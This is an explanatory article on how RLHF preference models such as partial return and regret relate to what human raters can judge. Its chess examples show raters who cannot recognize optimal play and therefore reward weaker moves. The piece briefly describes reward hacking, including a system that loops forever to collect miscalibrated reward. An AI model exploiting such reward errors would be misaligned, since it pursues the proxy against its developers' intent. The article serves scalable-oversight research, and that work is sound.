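# Human Judgments of Regret When Evaluators Cannot Recognize Optimal Play

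## How AI systems learn from human comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its behavior. Usually, a person called the rater compares two examples of behavior and picks the better one. Developers collect many of these choices, fit a model that predicts them, and train the system to do what the model predicts people will prefer. The advantage is that nobody has to write a formula for good behavior. But raters must be able to tell which behavior is better, and AI systems now do a good deal of work that their raters could not do as well.

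For example, a club chess player might compare two moves that a far stronger program has suggested. One wins a pawn, and the other puts a rook on a square where it seems to do nothing. The player picks the move that wins the pawn. It is hard to tell whether that choice reflects the quality of the two moves or only the player's idea of what good chess looks like.

Chess players call such a program an engine. It searches through possible continuations and gives each position a score. The developers of Stockfish, a free engine, describe it as stronger than any human even on old hardware, and version 19 gained up to 44 Elo points over the previous version. An Elo rating estimates playing strength from game results. A player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76%, counting a draw as half a win. Schüle (2026) put Stockfish 18 at 3612 in *CEGT*, a rating list for engines. The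 highest rating any human has reached is 2882, but the two ratings come from separate pools of players, so the gap between them is only a rough guide to the difference in strength.

Scalable oversight is research on supervising AI systems at tasks where unaided people cannot reliably judge the work. The problem is as old as learning from human comparisons. In *Learning from human preferences* (2017), OpenAI acknowledged that its algorithm could perform only as well as the evaluator's intuition about what looks correct. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) formalizes a related limit: an evaluator must give the same verdict on any two inputs it cannot tell apart, so an evaluation can certify only what the evaluator can distinguish.

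### States, values and advantages

Reinforcement learning treats behavior as a series of decisions. A state is the situation at one moment (in chess, the position and whose turn it is). An action is a choice available in that state, and a policy is a rule for choosing actions. A reward function gives each step a number for how well it serves the person's goals. For a chess player who cares only about winning, the move that wins the game gets 1 and every other move gets 0.

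Suppose this player has three moves. Attacking leads to a sharp position with one more decision that matters, between a sacrifice that wins 90% of the time and a quiet defensive move that wins 40%. Trading pieces leads to an endgame the player wins 70% of the time, and retreating leads to a position the player wins 20% of the time. These percentages account for everything that happens later, including the opponent's replies.

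The value of a state is the total future reward expected from it under a given policy, which here is the chance of winning. An optimal policy gains the most expected reward from every state, so it attacks and then sacrifices. This gives the starting position an optimal value, written V*, of 0.9. The same position is worth 0.7 under the policy of a cautious player who trades now and would choose the quiet move after an attack.

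The advantage of an action under a policy is the expected reward from taking the action and then following the policy, minus the value of the state under that policy. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues write the optimal version as A\*(s, a) = Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s) in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), where Q\* is the expected reward from taking action a in state s and then playing optimally.

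| Move | Win chance, optimal play afterwards | Advantage under the optimal policy | Win chance, cautious play afterwards | Advantage under the cautious policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 0.9 | 0 | 0.4 | −0.3 |
| Trade | 0.7 | −0.2 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Retreat | 0.2 | −0.7 | 0.2 | −0.5 |

Under an optimal policy, no move has a positive advantage, because none is better than the move the policy already makes. Under a weaker policy, some moves can. After the attack, for example, the sacrifice has an advantage of +0.5 under the cautious player's policy. The attack itself is the best move if an optimal player finishes the game, but only the second best if the cautious player does. A rater who does not see the sacrifice will reasonably think the trade is better than the attack.

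### From a choice to a training signal

The modern method dates from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). Earlier researchers had trained systems on human rankings, mostly in small or simplified settings. Christiano and colleagues made the approach work with deep neural networks, on simulated robots and Atari games.

Their system ran three processes at once. The policy acted in its environment, and software cut recordings of its behavior into clips of one to two seconds and showed them to a person in pairs. The person marked one clip as better, called them equal, or declined to compare them, in which case the system discarded the pair. A separate network, the reward model, learned to predict these judgments, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trained the policy to collect as much predicted reward as possible. The improved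 policy then supplied new clips.

To get from a choice to a number, the researchers assumed that each segment has a hidden score and that the difference between two scores sets the odds of the choice. If the scores are S₁ and S₂, then

P(rater prefers segment 1) = exp(S₁) / (exp(S₁) + exp(S₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(S₁ − S₂)))

The right-hand side is a logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any difference into a probability between 0 and 1. Statisticians call the whole formula the Bradley–Terry model. A formula that gives the probability that a rater prefers one segment to another is called a preference model. Christiano and colleagues compare the Bradley–Terry model to Elo ratings, in which a difference in points predicts who wins.

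Suppose the reward model gives the three steps of one clip rewards of 1, 0 and 2, and the three steps of another 1, 1 and 0. Each clip's score is the sum of its rewards, so the scores are 3 and 2. The difference is 1, and the predicted chance that the rater prefers the first clip is 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or about 73%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices more probable. The penalty for each choice is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, which is 0.31 if the rater picked the first clip and 1.31 if the rater picked the second. The prediction depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 5 to both would not change it.

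People also make careless mistakes, so Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the rater answers at random. This lowers the 73% to about 71% and keeps any prediction from going above 95%. The correction is sensible for lapses of attention, but it doesn't fix the club player's mistakes, which all lean in the same direction. If club players prefer the trade to the attack nine times in ten, the plain formula fits their choices best with a score difference of ln 9, about 2.2, in favor of the weaker move. Collecting more of their judgments makes that estimate more precise but doesn't correct it.

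The results were good on tasks that raters could follow. Contractors got one or two sentences of instructions and took three to five seconds per comparison. With 700 human comparisons per task, the system nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward across eight simulated robotics tasks. Results on Atari games were more mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons. In Qbert, the system never got past the first level when trained on human feedback. The researchers thought this might be because short clips of the game are confusing and hard to evaluate.

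Language models are now the best-known application. Knox and colleagues point out that a segment in this setting is usually a single step, meaning one whole answer to a prompt. Humans no longer supply all the comparisons. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert reports that the balance of human and AI judgments used to train the latest models is not publicly known, and that developers can build pairs automatically where software can check an answer, as in much of mathematics. Human judgment matters most where software cannot check the answer, and raters' errors are also hardest to catch there.

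### The partial return assumption

The formula does not define the score. Christiano and colleagues used the sum of the rewards within the segment, as in the three-step example. This sum, called the partial return, ignores whatever comes before or after the segment. Most later work also assumed partial return, according to *SP3O* (2026), and new methods such as *PrefO2O* (2026) still do. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) identifies two mainstream preference models, one based on partial return and the other on regret. Regret is the expected reward lost by taking the segment's actions instead of playing optimally.

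Partial return works tolerably well when rewards arrive often, but in chess the only reward comes at the end of the game. If one segment shows White blundering a queen and another shows White building a winning attack, and both stop before the game is over, each scores 0. The predicted probability that a person prefers the attack is therefore 50%. Knox and colleagues name Go and soccer as games with the same structure.

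Christiano and colleagues noticed that in Atari games with rare rewards, two clips often both scored zero. Such ties never made up a large majority of the data, and an occasional tie is still informative. Ties are a much bigger problem in chess when only the result earns a reward. If 40-move games are split into five-move segments, seven in eight segments end before the result, so two segments chosen at random will both be unfinished, and therefore tied, about 77% of the time.

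Real raters would not be indifferent to the lost queen. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) use chess to argue that someone whose only goal is to win will still judge a stretch of play by how the game seems likely to go on from there. The raters' choices therefore contain information, but fitting a reward function to them causes a problem. The true reward function, which gives 1 for a win and 0 otherwise, predicts that raters are equally likely to choose either of two unfinished stretches, but the recorded choices favor some over others. A reward function that rewards whatever the raters liked to see during the game, such as captured pieces or a well-defended king, will fit those choices better. A system trained on that function pursues what the raters believed would help win the game as though it were the goal.

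As evidence that raters look ahead, Marklund and Van Roy cite the 2017 robotics experiments by Christiano and colleagues, in which the learned reward gave credit to behavior that usually comes before high reward. However, Christiano and colleagues reported this effect for runs with 1,400 labels from a program that compared only summed rewards, so no human foresight was involved. Their experiment with the racing game Enduro is better evidence. Human raters tended to favor any progress toward passing another car, and the resulting system beat one that the same kind of algorithm had trained on the game's own score.

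With language models, partial return leaves nothing out if a single reply completes the task. It misses later results when the reply comes early in a long conversation or is one step in a software project, much as it does in an unfinished game.

### Four things a rater might be able to do

Knowing good play involves at least four abilities, and a rater can have some without the others. The first is producing the best action, as when a player in the three-move example finds the attack unaided. The second is recognizing the best action. A player who would never have found the attack might still see that it is best once someone points it out. The third is ranking two inferior actions. A player can see that the trade beats the retreat without suspecting that the attack exists. The fourth is saying how far an action falls short, which here means knowing that the trade gives up 0.2 and the retreat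 0.7.

RLHF began with tasks where people can recognize the behavior they want but cannot necessarily demonstrate it. Christiano and colleagues wanted to train systems on such tasks, and they taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time. Nearly anyone can see whether the robot landed upright, though few people could steer it through a backflip. Lambert gives the same intuition for language models, that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one.

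For reasoning problems, the gap between solving and checking may be smaller than that suggests. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026), 195 American adults each solved three problems and graded nine solutions to others. They solved 80.8% correctly. As graders, they were right on 83.1% of the sound solutions but only 74.5% of those that reached a correct answer by faulty reasoning, and they did little better than chance when part of the reasoning was missing. Grading took them less time than solving but was not much more accurate. Most participants could solve these problems, though, so the study does not show how people grade solutions to problems they can't solve.

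To compare answers, a rater has to rank them. Lambert notes that the chosen answer is often only the better of those shown, and that a system can learn from a pair in which both answers are wrong. This seems to help the club player. When two moves start from the same position, the value of the best move there cancels out, so the trade beats the retreat by 0.5 whether the player compares winning chances (0.7 against 0.2) or shortfalls (0.2 against 0.7). The player can therefore rank the two moves without finding the attack.

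This only partly solves the problem. The rater still has to judge what each move leads to, and anyone who misses the sacrifice will undervalue the attack whenever it is one of the two options. The cancellation also works only when both options start from the same position. The segments in the 2017 experiments generally began in different states, which, as Christiano and colleagues acknowledged, complicates the interpretation of the comparisons. For example, one chess segment might show a player letting a 90% chance of winning slip to 80%, while another shows a player in trouble finding the only move that keeps a 30% chance. The second player made better decisions despite being in a worse position, but a rater must know the best available play in each segment to see that.

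Saying how far an action falls short is probably the hardest of the four. Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons over numerical scores because people gave comparisons much more consistently. Some developers ask raters how strongly they prefer an answer, on scales of up to eight points, but Lambert reports that they have typically reduced the reply to a win or loss before training. They then have to use the logistic formula to estimate the sizes of the gaps from how often raters choose one option over another. That estimate is sound only if raters disagree or waver more when the difference is small, but a club player may be equally unsure about a subtle move that wins the game and a subtle move that loses it.

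Any preference model therefore assumes that raters have some of these abilities. Partial return requires only that the rater can add up rewards. The regret model requires much more. Knox and colleagues, who proposed it, explicitly assume that a rater shown a segment can tell whether its actions were optimal, and they add that this holds less well in domains where the rater has less expertise.

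## Regret as a model of human preferences

The regret model keeps the logistic formula that Christiano and colleagues used but replaces partial return with regret, so the rater is more likely to choose the segment whose actions give up less reward:

P(rater prefers segment 1) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(regret₂ − regret₁)))

Knox and colleagues build regret up one step at a time. In each step, someone in state s takes action a, earns reward r and arrives in state s′. Suppose for now that chance plays no part. Before the step, the best available play was worth V\*(s). After it, the most anyone can still end up with is the reward just earned plus the value of the new state. The regret of the step is the difference:

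V\*(s) − (r + V\*(s′))

Most of the terms disappear when these differences are added up over a segment, because each state in the middle is the end of one step and the start of the next. What remains is the deterministic form of regret:

regret = V\*(start) − partial return − V\*(end)

Regret therefore depends on three things, which are the partial return, how good the situation was at the start, and how good it is at the end. In one task, for example, a robot loses 1 point for every step it needs to reach a goal. Two segments begin five steps from the goal. In one the robot moves two steps closer, and in the other it moves two steps away.

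| Segment | Start value | Partial return | End value | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps toward the goal | −5 | −2 | −3 | 0 |
| Two steps away from it | −5 | −2 | −7 | 4 |

The partial returns are equal, so the older model predicts that the rater picks each robot 50% of the time. The regret model predicts that the rater picks the robot heading for the goal about 98% of the time, which is surely closer to what people would do.

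Partial return can also favor the wrong segment. Knox and colleagues describe two clips. In the first, a car speeds toward a brick wall, and the clip stops just before the crash. In the second, a car escapes a likely crash with a scrape. Only the second car has lost any reward so far, so partial return favors the first. Regret favors the second because its situation improved greatly, while the first car's became hopeless.

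The two models agree in the special case where two segments start in the same state, run to the end of the task and involve no chance, because the start values then cancel and the end values are zero. Their disagreement therefore concerns segments that stop before the task ends or that start in different states, and the clips that raters see often do both.

### Separating decisions from luck

The deterministic form goes wrong when chance affects the outcome, because it counts bad luck as regret. In the earlier chess example, the player has attacked and must choose between a sacrifice that wins 90% of the time and a quiet move that wins 40%. If the player sacrifices and loses, the deterministic formula gives a regret of 0.9 − 0 = 0.9. If the player makes the quiet move and happens to win, it gives 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, so the better decision gets the worse score.

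Knox and colleagues correct this by adding back the luck in each step, which is the amount by which the result beat or missed what the action could be expected to bring: (r + V\*(s′)) − Q\*(s, a). The actual result then cancels out, and the general form is

regret of one step = V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a) = −A\*(s, a)

The regret of a segment is the sum of the regrets of its steps. The sacrifice now has a regret of 0 whether it wins or loses, and the quiet move has a regret of 0.5 either way. Regret is always 0 for an optimal segment and positive for any other, which is not true of the deterministic form when chance is involved.

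The general form of regret implies that a rater is indifferent between a sound gamble that paid off and the same gamble when it failed, but people may not judge this way. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either the decision or the result, and that training or interface design can push them toward one or the other. Later experiments tested this idea. They also remark that the deterministic form seems to suit raters who judge by results, because it includes the effects of luck. The two forms therefore describe two kinds of rater, and their predictions differ in any task that involves chance.

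### What unlimited comparisons would reveal

Part of the case for regret concerns which preference model one would want raters to follow, whether or not they actually do. Knox and colleagues judge this by identifiability, meaning whether unlimited comparisons would determine a reward function with the same optimal policies as the true one. They prove from four premises that the regret model meets this criterion.

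1. The rater's choices depend on regret. The rater picks the segment with lower regret more than half the time and splits evenly when the two are equal. The logistic curve is unnecessary, and a rater who never slips also qualifies.
2. The regret in question is the real one, computed from the true reward function and the true optimal values.
3. The data contain every possible pair of segments of a given length, each of them infinitely many times.
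4. The learner fits the same preference model and searches through every possible reward function, so the best fit reproduces every choice probability exactly.

If the fitted reward function reproduces all the probabilities, it orders the segments by regret in the same way as the true one. Regret cannot fall below zero, and only optimal segments reach zero, so the segments with the least regret are exactly the optimal ones. The actions in those segments are all the optimal actions in every state, and they determine the optimal policies. The true and fitted reward functions therefore have the same optimal policies.

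The second premise is the harder one to satisfy here. The proof derives the optimal policy from the segments the rater ranks highest, so it applies only if those are all the optimal segments and no others. If the rater never sees that the sacrifice works, even infinite data cannot correct the ranking.

Preferences based on partial return can fail to identify the best action even when the rater makes no errors. In the simplest counterexample, a person can play safe and get 0, or take a risk that is equally likely to win some amount or lose 10. If the win is worth 11, the risk is worth 0.5 on average and is the better choice. If the win is worth 9, the risk is worth −0.5 on average and playing safe is better. In both cases, an error-free rater who judges by partial return ranks the win first, the safe choice second and the loss last, so no number of these comparisons can show which action is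 better.

When a win is worth 11, both risky segments have a regret of 0 and the safe one has a regret of 0.5, so a rater who judges by regret prefers even the losing gamble to playing safe. When a win is worth 9, the rater prefers the safe segment to both risky ones.

Real raters do make mistakes, and those mistakes carry information. Under the logistic formula, a rater would choose the safe segment over the winning one about once in 8,100 comparisons if the win is worth 9, and about once in 60,000 if it is worth 11. With enough data, a learner could distinguish the two values. But the method would then depend on people making mistakes at exactly the rates the formula predicts, which Knox and colleagues call an undesirable crutch.

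Partial return also fails in two ways that don't depend on perfect raters. The first occurs in tasks whose length depends on what the system does. Adding the same constant to the reward for every step leaves the difference between two equally long segments unchanged, so partial return predicts the same choices, but the best behavior can change completely. If the robot gains a point per step instead of losing one, it should avoid the goal forever. The second involves the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks rewards the later they arrive. When a segment is a single step, partial return contains no later rewards to shrink, so the comparisons can't be used to infer how much the future matters. Single-step segments are the usual case in training language models.

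### The delivery experiment

To find out how people choose, Knox and colleagues built a small driving game in which a van moves around a ten-by-ten grid of streets. Reaching the destination earns $50 and hitting a sheep costs $50, and either ends the trip. Each move costs $1 on ordinary road and $2 on brick. Some squares hold a coin worth $1 or a roadblock that costs $1.

The researchers recruited 143 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Each person learned the rules by driving the van around practice maps, then compared 40 to 50 pairs of three-move segments, answering left, right, the same or can't tell. The researchers dropped 58 people who did poorly on a quiz about the rules and another 35 who had at least once preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one. That left 50 people and 1,812 preferences.

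The main comparison measured how well each model predicted the choices using the true rewards. The score is the average of the penalty described earlier, so lower is better.

| Model | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Guessing 50% every time | 0.69 |
| Partial return | 0.62 |
| Regret | 0.57 |
| Free weights on start value, partial return and end value | 0.55 |

Regret improved on guessing by roughly 60% more than partial return did, but none of the models predicted very well. Regret's loss of 0.57 is equivalent to giving every actual choice a probability of about 56%, compared with 54% for partial return. Some of this loss is unavoidable, because any model's loss on an answer of "the same" is at least 0.69. The researchers deliberately picked many pairs on which the two models disagree, so the gap between them might be smaller on a random sample of driving.

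A separate test supports the same conclusion. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people still tended to prefer the segment where the van's prospects improved more. The correlation was about 0.3 and very unlikely to be due to chance.

The last row of the table is perhaps the most informative. It comes from a formula that can weight the three ingredients of deterministic regret however best fits the data. If partial return has a weight of 1, the regret model requires a weight of 1 on the end value and −1 on the start value. The fitted weights were 0.94 and −0.53. People took almost full account of where a segment ended, but gave the starting point only about half the weight that regret requires. (With no weight on it at all, they would have been judging by something close to bootstrapped return, a rival model.)

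This matters because the start value makes regret a comparison with the best possible play. In the earlier pair of chess segments, one player slips from a 90% chance of winning to 80%, while the other keeps a 30% chance. The second player has the lower regret, 0 against 0.1, but the weights from the delivery game would give the first player the higher score, 0.28 against 0.12. Nobody has shown that chess raters use those weights, but a rater who only half corrects for the starting position will often reward people for having started in a good one.

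Knox and colleagues then trained reward functions on the human choices and tested how well the resulting policies drove. With roughly 18 to 90 choices, the regret model reached near-optimal driving more often than the partial return model. With about 180 or more, both models always reached it, but only partial return needed a second batch of data to do so. On the first batch, it always did worse than driving at random, so the researchers collected the second specifically to improve its results. The new pairs included segments that ended at different times, which can reveal whether an extra move costs or earns money.

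The finding has influenced how other researchers simulate raters. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), for instance, compares complete runs because partial return on shorter segments does not match human judgments. Comparing complete runs makes it harder to work out which step deserves the credit.

### How far the result carries to harder tasks

Knox and colleagues designed the game so that people could easily spot bad driving but would have trouble working out the best route from most squares. They did this partly to test the regret model under unfavorable conditions, since the model assumes that people always favor optimal segments. The result is encouraging because people's choices tracked true regret better than they tracked partial return, even though the raters probably could not have computed the best route.

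There are good reasons not to extend this result to chess or to advanced AI work. The raters could see the whole map and knew exactly what everything was worth, and the researchers had removed those who didn't understand the rules. A rater could get most comparisons right with a rule of thumb such as "closer to the destination is better, and stay away from sheep," because the rule usually agrees with V\* on such a map. In chess, the corresponding rule might be to count the pieces, and strong players profit from positions where that rule fails. The experiment therefore shows that people can approximate regret when value is easy to estimate by eye, but it provides little evidence about tasks where a good position looks bad.

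The study compared raters' choices with the regret that the researchers calculated, not with what the raters believed about the best route. When a choice departed from the prediction, the data don't show whether the rater misjudged the route or was judging by something other than regret.

Knox and colleagues caution that the regret model fits less well where raters have less expertise, and that caveat applies fully here. They compare their assumption to a common one in imitation learning, where systems copy human demonstrations and researchers treat the demonstrations as optimal apart from some noise. The comparison is apt, but RLHF appealed to researchers partly because it could handle tasks that people cannot demonstrate well. If the regret model holds only where people know what optimal behavior looks like, it loses some of that appeal.

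*SP3O* objects that a person who does not know the optimal policy cannot meaningfully estimate how far a segment falls short of it. It proposes instead that the rater only guess how well the policy being shown will do from that point on. This is often easier, though someone who misreads a chess position will get it wrong too.

### Mistaking advantage for reward

If people judge by regret, most RLHF systems have been using the wrong model of human preferences. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2024) try to explain why these systems work anyway.

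The two models differ only in what the number for each step means, so the same code fits those numbers to human choices. The fitted numbers are rewards if the raters judged by partial return, but optimal advantages if they judged by regret, even if the developers call them rewards. Developers usually then train a policy to collect as much of this supposed reward as possible.

Mistaking optimal advantages for rewards is harmless when the numbers are fitted perfectly. In the chess example, the attack and the sacrifice both have an optimal advantage of 0, the trade has −0.2, the quiet move −0.5 and the retreat −0.7. Adding these up as rewards gives 0 for attacking and then sacrificing, −0.2 for trading, −0.5 for attacking and then playing the quiet move, and −0.7 for retreating. This order matches the true chances of winning, which are 90%, 70%, 40% and 20%. Knox and colleagues prove that the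 optimal policies stay the same in general, because the best action in every state scores 0 and always taking it gives the highest possible total.

Learning may even be easier with advantages than with true rewards. In chess, the true reward arrives only at the end of the game, but an advantage immediately indicates whether a move was good. In simulated grid worlds, a standard learning algorithm needed less experience with advantages. It needed none if it picked the action with the highest advantage, which is the correct way to use advantages.

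Small errors in the fitted advantages cause problems when the advantages are used as rewards. Comparisons between segments of equal length cannot determine the overall level of the advantages, so the best action in each state may come out at 0.1 or −0.1 instead of 0. At 0.1, a system that can go around in circles gains reward on every lap and can keep gaining it by never finishing. At −0.1, every step reduces the total reward, so the system will end the task as soon as it can, even when it ought to continue. In the preprint of the same paper, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) trained 1,080 policies on simulated preferences. Treating advantages as rewards changed performance in 75 of them, and in 73 of those the sign of the total reward around the best available loop correctly predicted whether performance would improve or worsen.

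Developers can reduce the problem by adding segments that continue past the end of the task, with a reward of zero for each extra step. This moves the best action's number closer to 0, but not all the way. A second drawback, which is harder to fix, is that an advantage depends on what can happen next, so it may mislead if the environment changes. A reward function is more likely to carry over.

### One algorithm, two readings

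Developers usually train a chatbot to make each reply score as high as possible by itself, even though an early reply affects the rest of the conversation. Under the partial return interpretation, this amounts to setting the discount factor to 0, which ignores everything after the current reply. Knox and colleagues find no justification for that choice in the work they review.

Under the regret interpretation, the assumption is unnecessary. A reply's score is its optimal advantage, which already covers the rest of the conversation, so choosing the highest-scoring reply is the right policy for any discount factor. The algorithm doesn't change. The preprint adds that this treats a whole reply as one action. Models construct that action one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, but the user responds only to the finished reply.

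The readings lead to different algorithms once raters compare sequences of several replies. Knox (2023) points out in the talk *Your RLHF fine-tuning is Secretly Applying a Regret Preference* that partial return with a discount factor of 0 would then ignore every reply after the first. Knox also suggests that RLHF works well on language models because annotators judge by regret and developers have unknowingly been applying the matching model.

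That is a reasonable hypothesis, but the success of chatbots is weak evidence for it. Both models lead to the same algorithm when segments are single replies, so good results cannot favor one over the other. Under the regret model, developers no longer have to assume that later turns are irrelevant, but only because annotators are supposed to have taken those turns into account already. That is easy when the question is about the capital of Peru, but to judge the first design decision in a large software project, an annotator would have to foresee how the project would go under the best possible continuation.

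### Learning a policy without a reward function

The regret model was hard to use at first because calculating regret requires the optimal values, which change every time the learner adjusts its guess about the reward function. Knox and colleagues used an approximation that worked on small grids with simple rewards.

Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, found a way around the calculation. They work in a version of reinforcement learning that gives the policy a bonus for keeping its choices varied, so the optimal policy gives every action some probability and better actions more. In this setting, a known result links the optimal policy π\* to the optimal advantage:

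A\*(s, a) = α log π\*(a | s)

Here π\*(a | s) is the probability of action a in state s, and α sets the size of the bonus. An action's advantage is therefore α times the logarithm of its probability under an optimal policy. Hejna and colleagues substitute this into the regret model, so the learner doesn't need to estimate a reward or a value. It adjusts the policy directly until the policy's probabilities fit the rater's choices.

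Suppose α is 1 and there is no discounting. The current policy would take the two actions in one segment with probabilities 0.5 and 0.4, and the two in another with probabilities 0.5 and 0.1. The products are 0.20 and 0.05, so the predicted chance that the rater prefers the first segment is 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.05), or 80%. If the rater picks the second segment instead, training makes its actions more likely relative to those in the first.

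This also removes the problem with the overall level of the numbers, because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. Hejna and colleagues prove that with unlimited preferences from a rater who follows the regret model, the method recovers the optimal policy. They also prove that with any amount of data, it learns a policy that is optimal for some reward function, though not necessarily the rater's. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a popular way to train language models on comparisons without a separate reward model, is the special case in which each segment is a single action and both segments in a comparison start from the same state.

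In tests on six simulated robot-arm tasks, the method matched or beat the main alternative on most of them, and it trained 1.6 times faster with about a quarter of the parameters. But software generated the preferences. Hejna and colleagues calculated regret using a policy that succeeded at the tasks every time, so the preferences were based on a comparison with near-optimal behavior.

Results with real human preferences were mixed. Hejna and colleagues used existing sets of 100 or 500 comparisons of simulated walking and hopping robots. On one hopping dataset the method scored 109, against 89 and 87 for two methods that first learn a reward. On one walking dataset it scored 48, against 72 and 77. The researchers suspect that the walking preferences did not follow the regret model, because a single person had produced them using rules planned in advance. If so, the method is sensitive to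 how raters judge, and four small datasets are too few to show how often that will be a problem.

Later work has extended the approach. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) builds on the same derivation, and Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, apply regret to the steps of a language model's reasoning. They argue that people judge an unfinished solution by imagining how it will continue and what the writer could have done instead. With a small model and a correction for length, their method won 37% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, a test in which an AI judge compares answers, while DPO won 24%. Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, a method based on a different theory of human judgment, did better on another benchmark, Arena-Hard.

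These gains are stronger evidence about training than about people. Kim and colleagues trained on synthetic preferences and, for mathematics, on pairs of one correct and one incorrect solution. The mathematics labels therefore came from known answers, and nobody had to recognize good reasoning to supply them.

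## What a comparison conveys when the rater misjudges the best action

A rater has no access to the true optimal values, so the regret behind a real comparison has to come from the rater's own estimates. Perceived regret is regret with those estimates in place of the true values:

perceived regret = V̂(s) − Q̂(s, a)

Here V̂(s) is what the rater thinks the best play from state s could achieve, and Q̂(s, a) is what the rater thinks action a would achieve with good play afterwards. A rater can be wrong about either, and the two mistakes have very different effects.

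A new chess position has three possible moves. With best play afterwards, a sacrifice wins 80% of the time, a solid move 65% and a blunder 30%. A club player sees the piece the sacrifice gives up but not the attack that follows, and estimates the sacrifice's winning chance at 45%. The player's estimates for the solid move (60%) and the blunder (35%) are nearly right.

| Move | True win chance | Rater's estimate | Error | True regret | Perceived regret |
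|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sacrifice | 0.80 | 0.45 | −0.35 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Solid move | 0.65 | 0.60 | −0.05 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Blunder | 0.30 | 0.35 | +0.05 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The last column assumes that the player takes the best move they can see, worth 0.60, for the best there is.

### The best possible move cancels out

When two actions start from the same state, the difference between their perceived regrets is

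[V̂(s) − Q̂(s, b)] − [V̂(s) − Q̂(s, a)] = Q̂(s, a) − Q̂(s, b)

The estimate of the best possible play cancels out of each comparison, just as the true value did when the earlier player compared the trade with the retreat. A player who suspected that some move was worth 0.90 would add 0.30 to all three perceived regrets and make the same choices. Only errors about the two moves being compared can lead the player to choose wrongly.

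The logistic formula turns these differences into choice probabilities. Win chances never differ by more than 1, so the example multiplies the differences by a scale factor of 10. Otherwise the formula would predict nearly random choices.

| Comparison | Probability with true values | Probability with the rater's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Sacrifice preferred to solid move | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| Solid move preferred to blunder | 0.97 | 0.92 |
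| Sacrifice preferred to blunder | 0.99 | 0.73 |

The player gets the most important comparison backwards but still rejects the blunder.

Two answers to the same prompt also start from the same state, so the cancellation applies to most of the comparisons that developers use to train language models. These single-step comparisons largely erase the differences between preference models, as Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) point out in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, but the rater's errors about the answers remain.

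In longer segments, only the first baseline is sure to cancel. After one move the two positions differ, and regret compares each later move with the best move in its own position. Those later baselines also cancel if the rater's estimates are consistent, meaning that they value each move exactly as much as the position it leads to. But raters may change their minds as they watch, for example by condemning the sacrifice and then noticing, two moves later, that the attack is winning. The sum of perceived regret over the moves still includes 0.15 for the sacrifice, whereas a rater who judges by the final position would give it full credit.

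### Scores and different starting positions

The baseline matters again when a rater scores one action alone. The solid move gives up 0.15, but the club player, asked how much it gives up, sees nothing better and answers 0. The answer would still be 0 if the player had valued the solid move at exactly 0.65, so the whole error comes from not knowing the best move. A system that already gets full marks for the solid move can't raise its score by finding the sacrifice.

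Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, finds the same contrast in a general model of fallible evaluators, such as hiring panels and peer reviewers. An error that shifts every candidate's score equally leaves their ranking unchanged, but it can change who meets a fixed passing mark. In one calculation, evaluators choose up to 10 of 100 candidates, and the average quality of the pool drifts without their knowledge. Ranking captured 96% of the quality a perfect selector would have found, however far the pool drifted. A fixed mark captured between 64% and 85%, mostly because it left places unfilled. Ranking does not protect against an error that affects some candidates more than others, like the club player's error about the sacrifice.

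Comparisons across different positions have the same weakness as scores. Suppose the club player also sees a simple endgame and understands it perfectly. The best move there wins 70% of the time, and the move in the segment wins 62%, so its regret is 0.08. The solid move in the first position has a regret of 0.15, so a rater with the true values would prefer the endgame move about 67% of the time. The club player thinks the solid move has no regret and prefers the endgame move only 31% of the time. Such comparisons favor play in positions where the rater can't see what the system missed.

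People in the delivery experiment gave the starting value roughly half its proper weight. A chess rater who did the same would cut this error roughly in half.

### When errors reverse a preference

Write e(a) for the rater's error about action a, which is the estimate minus the true value. If a is truly better than b, the rater will usually choose b anyway when

e(b) − e(a) > Q\*(s, a) − Q\*(s, b)

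The order of two moves flips when the difference between their errors exceeds the true gap. For the sacrifice and the solid move, the errors differ by 0.30 and the true gap is 0.15, so the order flips. For the solid move and the blunder, the errors differ by 0.10 and the gap is 0.35, so the order holds. The sacrifice still ranks above the blunder, but only narrowly, because the errors differ by 0.40 and the gap is 0.50.

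The size of a player's errors matters less than how much they differ between moves. A player who underrated all three moves by 0.35 would still rank them correctly.

The rule also limits the loss from a flipped comparison, which can never exceed the difference between the rater's errors on the two options. A rater who is slightly wrong about everything will make many wrong choices between nearly equal moves, but each loss will be small. A large loss from one comparison requires a large misjudgment of at least one option. Small losses can still add up, because a game or a software project contains many decisions.

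### Random errors, shared errors and ceilings

Whether developers can repair the flipped comparison depends on the source of the error. It might be a slip that varies from one judgment to the next, or a mistake that every rater makes. It might also reflect a ceiling, a level of play above which better moves look like mistakes to raters. The usual remedies are to collect more comparisons, fit a noise parameter (a scale factor for how erratic raters' choices are) and take a majority vote.

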